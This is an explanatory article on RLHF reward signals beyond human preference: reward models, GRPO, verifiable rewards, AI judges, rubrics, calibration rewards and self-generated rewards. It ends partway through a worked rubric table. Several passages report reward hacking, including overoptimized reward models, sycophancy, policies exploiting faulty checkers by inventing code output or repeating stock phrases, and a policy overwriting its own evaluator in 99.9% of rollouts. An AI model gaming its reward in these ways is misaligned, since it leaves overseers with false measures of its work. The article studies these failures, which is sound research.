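# Reward signals for RLHF beyond human preference: verifiers, AI judges, image rewards and tool-use rewards

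## What is a reward signal, and why look beyond human preference?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model towards qualities that people can recognize but cannot write down as a formula, such as helpfulness. Most people can look at two replies and pick the better one, and RLHF turns many such picks into a score that a training algorithm can use. Developers applied the method to summarization and question answering, and then to general assistants such as OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT.

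The model being trained is the policy, and one complete attempt by the policy at a prompt is a rollout. The reward signal is a numerical score of how good a rollout was. The training algorithm uses this score to change the policy so that rollouts with high rewards become more likely. The score does not have to come from a person. Developers now also get it from programs that check answers (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR) and from AI models that grade against written criteria, and they reward images and tool use as well as text. These newer signals reuse much of the machinery of RLHF, and some have the same faults.

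### From comparisons to a score

RLHF usually starts from a language model that has already learned to imitate answers written by people. Developers sample two or more answers to the same prompt from this model and ask a person which is better. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Before training, developers typically discard how strongly the person preferred an answer and keep only which one was chosen and which was rejected. The answers should come from the model being trained, called the policy, or a closely related model, because models write differently and the learned reward scores are more reliable for writing styles that the comparisons covered.

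The next step is to fit a preference reward model: a second language model with a small extra layer, so that it outputs one number for an answer instead of predicting the next word. The standard recipe, which Lambert derives in full, is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, $r$ the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The left-hand side is the probability that a person picks $y_c$ over $y_r$. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of three gives 95%. Training minimizes a loss, the negative logarithm of this probability, over all the comparisons. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point higher and 1.31 if it scores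 one point lower, so the correction is stronger in the second case.

The formula depends only on the difference between scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 7 has no meaning on its own.

Finally the developers train the policy against the reward model. The objective, in its usual form, is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

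where $D$ is the collection of prompts, $\pi$ is the policy, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. The first term is the average reward. The second is the KL penalty. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average, over answers that the policy itself writes, of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, and $\beta$ sets how much that distance costs. An answer that the policy produces ten times as readily as the reference model did adds about $2.3\beta$ to the penalty before averaging. The reason for the penalty is that the reward model learned from the kind of answer that an earlier model wrote, and far from those answers its scores are closer to guesses. Lambert sums up the whole objective as a proxy reward with a distance-based regularizer, and "proxy" is the word to keep in mind.

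### From a score to an update

For years the usual training algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO). It needs an extra network that estimates how much reward to expect, so that training can reinforce the answers that beat the expectation. That network is typically about as large as the policy, which makes it expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics, did away with it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm it introduced, samples several rollouts for one prompt and uses their average reward as the expectation. The advantage of rollout $i$ is

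$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

with $G$ the number of rollouts in the group.

If four rollouts receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the sample standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Training raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the first rollout and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other three, with a cap on how much any one change in probability can improve the training objective. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, even those in a pointless detour on the way to a correct answer. Published formulas differ slightly. Hugging Face's course documentation uses the sample standard deviation in its example, while *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) uses the population standard deviation, which would make the advantages above 1.73 and −0.58.

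If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt on that step. This is common. With groups of eight, *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted an average of 5.26 useful steps per run for easy prompts and 2.14 for a set of hard ones.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argued that dividing by the standard deviation gives questions different weights for no good reason. It also argued that GRPO introduces a bias by dividing each rollout's loss by its length, which penalizes a long wrong answer less per token than a short one and may be part of why answers grow during training. The variant without either division is called Dr. GRPO. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates the first effect exactly. For a prompt that the policy solves with probability $p$, GRPO weights a small improvement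 by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 for a prompt solved half the time and about 10 for one solved once in a hundred tries. It is less clear whether this matters much in practice. In a short test on a 1-billion-parameter model, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reported accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 for Dr. GRPO and 0.526 for the standard version, a gap no bigger than the spread between random seeds.

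GRPO works with any source of reward. *DeepSeekMath* used learned reward models, with 64 rollouts per question over about 144,000 questions. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark of competition problems rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. The same formula applies if the reward model is replaced by a program that compares the final answer with an answer key.

### Where human comparisons fall short

Cost is perhaps the most pressing problem with human preference data. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks, and warns that buyers should expect to discard a good part of the early batches. A team also cannot buy one set and use it for years, because the comparisons should be between answers from a recent version of the policy.

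People also disagree about which answer is better. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each answer has a single strength and treats all disagreement as noise. If half of the raters want a short answer and half want a detailed one, the two answers get equal fitted scores, just as they would if every rater found them equally good. Even the kind of noise that the model assumes can be heavy. In a 2026 experiment, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias used the model to simulate 300,000 labels, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless labels. That figure describes their simulation, not how often real raters disagree.

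Models also pick up biases from what raters like. Lambert lists preferences for long answers, certain formatting, good openings (prefix bias), and answers that flatter or agree with the user (sycophancy). OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it was sycophantic. Sycophancy is harder to detect and correct in training than length or formatting bias, because it reflects a tendency in the raters that labelling instructions rarely cover.

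The most serious problem with human preference as a reward signal is that raters cannot check some of the work they judge. A comparison records which answer a rater preferred, not whether either was correct, so two wrong proofs still yield a chosen and a rejected one. A rater who cannot follow the proofs will pick the more convincing one. The standard example is a 2017 experiment in which a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it.

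### What happens when training leans on the score

Training makes all of these faults worse because it searches for the answers the reward model scores highest, including those it scores highly by mistake. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human grading at every stage of many training runs would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of humans. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimized a policy against each smaller model using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Then they scored the results with the gold model.

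The small model's score went on climbing. The gold score rose at first and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the starting policy and the optimized one, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the rate at which it decays (this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty). For best-of-$n$ the peak lies at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and everything beyond it is wasted or harmful effort. The curves were more than a convenient fit: the team chose the best-of-$n$ formula on data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then used it to predict the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

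The KL penalty did not improve the result in these runs, which fits the textbook picture poorly. At a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty acted like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings. Larger reward models held up better. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models barely beat chance. Gao and colleagues mostly blame the decline on answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the model learns that longer is better without limit. In other experiments, they had seen policies write very long answers where a short one would have done.

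The gold model was only a model of human preference. The experiment therefore measures the gap between a small reward model and the source of its labels, but not the gap between those labels and what people want. The robot hand is an example of the second gap. The policies were also GPT-3 models, too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and Gao and colleagues cautioned against extrapolating to systems that could.

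Later work has mostly confirmed the shape of the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model to exploit. It used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

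Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more data helps. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Their theory gives a gain that grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

with $M$ the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that the policy may spend. Two things follow. A policy should move further from its reference model only as fast as the logarithm of the data grows, and each further gain costs far more data than the last: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. The measured peaks fit this curve very well ($R^2 = 0.992$ for the smallest proxy), but plain $\log M$ fits almost as well (0.990), so the square root is less secure than the slow growth. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted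 sampled answers rather than training a policy, and used no human raters. They also note from earlier work that combining several reward models, or scoring pessimistically where they are unsure, can soften over-optimization. Still, if the slow growth holds for real raters, buying more comparisons is a poor way out.

### Who judges, and what is judged

One alternative is to ask people for feedback other than comparisons. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classifies human feedback along nine dimensions. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested six types: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (a value attached to a kind of situation and action) and preferences between two such descriptions. They trained a reward model on each type in ten simulated environments, mainly walking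 robots and highway driving. The two descriptive types generally did best, demonstrations did best in one swimming task, and comparisons had no special advantage.

Averaging the six reward models matched the best single feedback type for one simulated robot but did no better than the average single type for another. Metz and colleagues also found that a reward model's agreement with the ground truth was a poor guide to how well the trained agent performed, so checking that agreement alone is not enough. They simulated all the feedback from expert agents and tested no language models, so the benefit of richer human feedback for chat assistants remains unproven.

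The other alternatives replace the human judge or reward something other than text, and discussions of rewards "beyond human preference" often conflate these two changes. The judge can be a person, a program or a model, and it can judge a text, an image, a tool call or a trajectory (the full record of every step in a long task). Midjourney and other image generators show users several pictures and, according to Lambert, their developers use the choices for RLHF. The judge is still a person, so one would expect the familiar human biases. A program can also judge text. For example, if a prompt asks for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, a few lines of code can decide which of two poems obeys. The result has the same form as any other preference pair but doesn't reflect anyone's taste.

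The table gives one example of a reward for each combination.

| What is judged | A person, often through a preference reward model | A program | A model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text answer | Choice between two replies | Final answer matches the key; code passes its tests | Grades against a written list of criteria |
| Answer about an image | Choice between two descriptions | Answer or marked region matches the label | Compares the answer with the picture |
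| Generated image | Choice among several pictures | File or layout meets a fixed specification | Grades how well the picture fits the prompt |
| Single tool call | Choice between two calls | Correct tool and arguments | Grades whether the call was useful |
| Whole trajectory | Choice between two runs | Required end state reached | Reads the record and grades it |

The columns overlap. An AI judge may have learned its standards from human comparisons, and a verifier, the check behind an RLVR reward, is usually a program but sometimes a model. The rows also don't show whether a reward is an outcome reward, given for the final result, or a process reward, given for individual steps. *DeepSeekMath* tried both with GRPO. In the process version, each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards for all steps that end at or after it, so a bad step can lower the advantage of the tokens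 that led up to it even when the final answer is correct.

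## What can an automatic checker reward?

When a short program can check the result of a task, a developer can base the reward on that check instead of human preference. Tülu 3 (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's open recipe for turning a pretrained model into an assistant (post-training), introduced the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for this approach. The reward is usually 1 if the check succeeds and 0 if it fails.

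DeepSeek-R1 (2025), a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the approach popular. Its developers combined GRPO with two simple rules that rewarded a correct final answer and the required format. They preferred rules to a learned score because rules seemed harder to exploit. Gupta and Joshi (2026) consider this choice sound in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, but warn that verifiers have their own failure modes.

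### How a check becomes a number

For a mathematics problem, the checker extracts the final answer, rewrites it in a standard form and compares it with the answer key. It may compare the two as strings, as numbers within some tolerance, or with symbolic algebra. If the key is "1/2", a plain string comparison gives "0.5" a reward of zero, even though the two are equal. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten correct answers. The audit also found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the key was 10,000 or more, presumably because of its tolerance.

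For code, the checker runs the program on test cases. The reward can be all or nothing, or the fraction of tests passed. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) used the fraction on simple Python problems with three tests each, so a program that passes two gets a reward of 0.67. A reply without a code block gets −0.25. But tests cover only the inputs somebody thought of. When researchers gave HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python tasks, 80 times as many tests, measured success rates fell by up to 28.9%. On 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software repairs, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests.

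Formal proofs come closest to a perfect check. The model writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small trusted program, the kernel, confirms that every step follows. The kernel only checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, so if somebody translated the original problem into Lean badly, a valid proof can prove the wrong statement. An audit of five Lean benchmarks reported 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and statements that nobody could prove.

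The simplest automatic checkers test whether a response follows an explicit instruction. If a prompt asks for at most 200 words, the program counts the words and returns 1 or 0. It can also check for a required keyword or a set number of bullet points. Such a check covers only the stated condition, so 200 words of nonsense would pass.

Even a perfect checker can only reward what the policy produces. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* by rewarding models for producing one particular film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned the task after a plateau of 40 steps, while a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. This is plausible because, with groups of eight rollouts, the first model would have at least one success in about a quarter of its groups,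 and the second in only 4%. A reward for partial progress, such as closeness to the target text, can get around the problem, but somebody has to define partial progress correctly.

### False positives and false negatives

Suppose a policy gives 100 answers, of which 40 are correct. The checker rejects 4 of the correct answers, a false-negative rate of 10%, and accepts 3 of the 60 wrong ones, a false-positive rate of 5%. A correct answer now earns 0.90 on average and a wrong one earns 0.05. With a perfect checker the gap between them would be 1, and here it is 0.85. In general the gap is

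$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

where FPR and FNR are the two error rates. While $J$ is positive, correct answers still earn more on average and training still pushes in the right direction, only more weakly. At $J = 0$ the reward contains no information, and below zero it favours wrong answers. All of this assumes that the errors are random, meaning that they depend on nothing except whether the answer is correct.

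False negatives and false positives do different damage within a GRPO group. If one of four rollouts is correct and the checker rejects it, all four rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. If the checker accepts the correct answer and one wrong answer, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and training reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the right one. Gupta and Joshi summarize a code-generation experiment by Rad and colleagues in which training with clean rewards reached a score of 20.8. With $J$ at 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

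Rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers, which is less harmful than accepting wrong ones. At least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they accept only 86% to 93% of the correct answers, and only 35% to 58% on general science questions. One remedy is to have a small model recheck the rejected answers. TinyV, which does this, raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step only 6% longer. Unit tests and AI judges tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong answers, although tests written by a model often reject correct programs.

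### Random errors mostly slow training down

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained Qwen3 8B, an open model from Alibaba, on 374 Python problems with corrupted rewards. In their main experiment, they inverted every test result for a group of rollouts with a fixed probability. At probabilities up to 20%, the trained model scored within one point of the 89.0% it reached with uncorrupted rewards. At 30% it scored about two points lower, and at 40% its performance dropped substantially.

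Inverting all the rewards in a group flips the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is $(1-2p)$ times its value without inversions. At $p = 0.2$, the average training signal therefore keeps the correct sign and 60% of its strength.

This is about the mildest noise one could choose, and the paper's title claims more than the results support. When Plesner and colleagues corrupted individual test results instead, a rate of only 10% lowered the best score from 90.0% to 85.4%. Their confidence intervals are also wide. At 20% group noise, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

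Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, when researchers trained it with purely random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Other model families mostly did not show this gain. One explanation is that the model had already seen the test, since it could reconstruct the rest of a problem from the first 60% of its text for 54.6% of the problems. Clay and colleagues add that random rewards can sharpen what a model already does well when the prompts are a narrow set of mathematics problems, but degrade its performance when the prompts are a broad mix. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 of which used a Qwen model, so any claim that RLVR tolerates bad rewards needs to be tested on other models.

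### Errors that a policy can learn to exploit

Real checkers usually fail on particular formats, words or inputs rather than at random, and a policy can learn which ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such faults into an otherwise perfect checker for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models with each faulty checker and measured the percentage of correct answers on new problems.

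| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of all correct answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

A checker that accepted half of all wrong answers lowered Qwen's score by only 3.4 points. Correct answers still received a reward of 1, while wrong ones averaged 0.5, so the reward still favored correct answers. With the "python" fault, any output containing that word received a reward of 1, so the model could get full reward without solving the sum.

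The two trigger words differ because of the behaviour that comes with them. A model that learns to open with "Certainly" can go on to do the sum properly. A model that learns to mention Python writes code it cannot run and then invents the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$,

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

where $S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain the trigger and $A^*$ is the advantage that a perfect checker would have given. A negative value means that outputs with the trigger are usually worse than average.

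How often the policy produces the trigger at the start of training also matters. The phrases "reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14. But "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of outputs, and rewarding it drove accuracy to 2%. "Let me verify" appeared in only 5.9%, and the policy reached 89% accuracy without ever adopting the phrase. These results would have been hard to predict before training from the checker's average error rate alone.

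Systematic false negatives did much less harm. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved almost as usual. OLMo kept answering in English but learned to confuse the language detector.

These faults were planted in a toy task. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky (2026)* studied existing faults in the tests of MBPP, the collection of Python problems that Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye also used. The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20, and the false positives did not grow over 800 steps. So a persistent error is not always exploitable. Other naturally occurring faults were worse. One AI judge tended to approve answers that began with stock reasoning phrases, and after training against it, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". In another experiment,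 a policy that could overwrite its own evaluator did so in 99.9% of rollouts and solved 1.2% of the problems.

### Is a cheap verifier good enough?

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) asked the same question about AI judges instead of programs. Their tasks were medical, legal and financial questions, each with a rubric, which is a written list of criteria that a judge scores one by one. They screened 52 models as judges, picked 12, and used these to train Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Three expensive models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) served as reference judges for both the cheap judges and the trained policies.

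The table shows some results on the hard medical questions. Wrong credit is the share of a judge's credited criteria that the reference judges considered unmet. Missed credit is the share of met criteria that the judge did not credit.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with references | Wrong credit | Missed credit | Score, 8B policy | Score, 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 20% | 13% | 0.34 | 0.26 |
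| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 26% | 22% | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.20 | 78% | 28% | 30% | 0.32 | – |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 30% | 17% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 43% | 23% | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 54% | 33% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | – | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Grading 1,000 tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B as the judge and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6. Across all three domains, the 8-billion-parameter policies trained with Gemma 4 26B achieved 95% of the improvement seen with the best judge in each comparison. However, the team picked this judge after seeing how well its policies did. Their alternative rule, choosing the cheapest judge with at least 80% agreement, achieved 82% of that improvement overall and only 46% on the full set of medical questions. They also never trained a policy with any of the expensive reference judges, so the benefit of paying for one is unknown.

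The Qwen3 8B judge agreed with the references about as often as Grok 4.20 did, but the policies trained with it ended up worse than if they had received no training. Plesner and colleagues could not determine the cause. The result shows that an agreement rate of 77% can accompany either a good outcome or a very bad one, as one would expect if the pattern of errors matters more than their number.

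The study did not test whether the policies learned to exploit their judges, but there are some warning signs. In the legal and financial runs, average answers grew from around 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, close to the 5,000-token limit. The extra tokens may have been useful detail or padding that the judges rewarded. The error rates were measured on a fixed set of answers written before training, so they may not hold for answers produced during training. In a separate medical experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge, but showed no such trend with a strong judge.

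The title is therefore true in a narrow sense, because a cheap judge can be good enough if its errors are hard to exploit. But developers can't use agreement measured in advance to determine whether the errors are hard to exploit. It would be safer to measure both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, as Gupta and Joshi recommend.

### Why right-or-wrong rewards favour guessing

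Even a perfect checker encourages guessing if it only returns 1 or 0. If a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly, a guess earns 0.2 on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Training will favour the guess, however small the chance of success, and the reward doesn't discourage the model from sounding certain about it.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 along with its answer, and used the reward

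$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score, a standard measure from weather forecasting. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

If the answer is correct with probability $p$, the average reward is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. The reward is therefore highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$ and so grows with the chance of being right. The model with the 20% guess earns 0.04 if it states a confidence of 20% and −0.6 if it claims certainty. It can't gain by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, because that earns 0.

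Unlike the Brier score, the logarithmic score lacks this last property. An honest 20% guess would earn about −0.3, so the model would do better to answer wrongly on purpose and say that the answer is wrong.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the needed paragraphs so that the model would often be unsure. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. RLCR reduced this error to 0.03, compared with 0.37 for ordinary RLVR, while accuracy was slightly lower (62.1% against 63.0%). On mathematics, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. On six datasets outside the training domain, RLVR raised the error from the untrained model's 0.40 to 0.46, while RLCR lowered it to 0.21.

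A model's confidence can be well calibrated without distinguishing its correct answers from its incorrect ones. For example, a model that is right 62% of the time would be perfectly calibrated if it stated 62% confidence in every answer. When one correct and one incorrect answer are picked at random, the RLCR model gave the correct one higher confidence about 69% of the time. This is better than ordinary RLVR, which was roughly at chance level, but still far from reliable.

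RLCR also doesn't teach a model to abstain. A guess with honestly stated confidence still gets a small reward on average, and the user has to decide which confidence is too low. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets (2026)* builds that threshold into the reward as a target $t$. It gives $1-t$ for a correct answer, $-t$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A guess with success probability $p$ gets $p - t$ on average, so answering is better than abstaining only if $p$ exceeds $t$. With a target of 50%, a guess with a 20% chance of being correct gets −0.3 on average. If a model answers whenever its confidence reaches the target, averaging this reward over all targets between 0 and 1 and doubling the result gives exactly the RLCR reward.

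*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration (2026)* generalizes this. For any non-negative continuous weighting $w(t)$ of the possible thresholds for which the first integral below is finite, it pays

$$f(c) = \int_0^c w(t)\,dt \quad\text{and}\quad g(c) = -\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt$$

for a correct and a wrong answer with stated confidence $c$. It proves that a model gains nothing under such a reward by misreporting its confidence or by holding back its best answer. The weighting $w(t) = 2(1-t)$ gives back RLCR. A developer who cares mostly about high-confidence answers could put more weight on high thresholds.

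### Rewards without an answer key

All the rewards so far need an answer key, a test suite or a judge. Some researchers have tried to do without, using only the policy's own outputs. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, describe the two main signals. The first is self-agreement: the policy answers the same question several times, and each rollout earns the fraction of readable answers that match its own. If five of eight rollouts say 12, two say 15 and one says 9, they earn 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, whichever answer is right. The second is self-certainty,

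$$R_{\text{cert}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the rollout, $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$, and $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution over all possible next tokens. The reward is high if the policy's predictions are far from uniform at each step, in other words if it is sure what to write next.

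Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own most common answer can work well at first, even when that answer is often wrong. In an early experiment with majority voting, the most common answer was correct for only 37% of questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. If three of ten rollouts agree on a wrong answer and the other seven each give a different wrong answer, the most common answer is wrong, but the seven rewards of zero are still correct. The method, called TTRL, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students.

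The policy can raise either reward without getting anything right, by agreeing with itself more often or writing more predictable text, and over long training runs it does. According to Gupta and Joshi, one large study found that every self-generated reward it tested collapsed by about 1,000 steps. In one of its majority-vote runs, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the rewards kept rising. Average accuracy can hide the early damage. In another study, models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained only 0.7%, although their overall accuracy stayed flat or rose.

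Joarder and colleagues saw the collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Training on either signal alone raised accuracy at first, but accuracy eventually fell to 0.0%. With self-certainty, the outputs shrank to templates of about 100 tokens, while with self-agreement they grew longer and more erratic. Using both signals together delayed the breakdown to around step 240. Adding a penalty on the 2% of tokens most responsible for the loss of variety kept the model at about 89% of its peak accuracy through step 340, when the experiment ended. Despite this improvement, neither signal can correct the policy if it settles on a shared mistake.

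A small amount of outside checking does more. In one experiment, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse if the researchers chose those problems deliberately rather than at random. In another, the majority answer counted only if a Lean proof confirmed it. Averaged over nine benchmarks, each of three models did about as well with this check as with a full answer key. One model averaged 35.40 with the proof check and 35.56 with the key.

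## How can an AI judge reward answers that cannot be checked?

Many requests to chat assistants have no answer key. Nobody can write a program that decides whether a letter of condolence is tactful, or whether a reply to a worried patient covers what a doctor would want. Developers used to leave such decisions to human raters and a preference reward model, but now they often use an AI judge.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, was an early version of this idea. An AI model read two answers to a prompt and picked the one that better fitted a written principle, and Anthropic trained a preference model on those picks. The AI replaced the human rater, but the rest of RLHF stayed much the same. More recent methods put the judge inside the training loop, where it grades the policy's rollouts directly. The judge can then apply different criteria to each prompt, but it has to read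 every rollout, which takes a lot of computation.

### Scores, comparisons and rubrics

The simplest judge scores each answer separately, say from 0 to 9, so eight rollouts take eight judge calls. Scores in this pointwise format often tie, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from. One remedy is to average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigns to it. If the judge puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8, the reward is 7.4.

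A pairwise judge instead reads two answers and picks the better one. The reward for a rollout is the share of the other rollouts in its group that it beats, so an answer that beats five of its seven rivals gets 0.71. This needs no absolute scale, but the judge must compare 28 pairs for eight rollouts and 120 for sixteen. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as with a pointwise one. The average reward in a group is always 0.5, so the training curve can't show whether the policy is improving, and they had to compare the policy with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o. Judges are also sensitive to the position of an answer, as *Reward Engine* (2026) notes from earlier work. A careful developer would therefore run every comparison in both orders, which doubles the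 number of judge calls.

A rubric breaks the decision into smaller ones. With seven criteria and eight rollouts, the judge either answers 56 narrow questions or checks each rollout once against the whole list. Rubrics can help even where an answer key exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics for mathematics that penalize spurious reasoning steps, which a right-or-wrong reward would miss.

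### A rubric worked through

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a set of about 20,000 medical questions, each with its own rubric. A language model wrote the rubrics from reference answers, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but correcting the whole deficit quickly is risky, so the reference answer is about 150 mEq.

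If the judge grades each criterion separately, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $k$ is the number of criteria, $w_j$ the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. With a single criterion that compares the answer with a key, this is ordinary RLVR. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by category: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. They phrased pitfalls positively, so that avoiding the mistake earns the points.

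Suppose reply A calculates 780 mEq from the patient's data and recommends giving all of it. Reply B recommends 150 mEq, explains why and warns of the risk, but does not show its calculations.

| Criterion | Category | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
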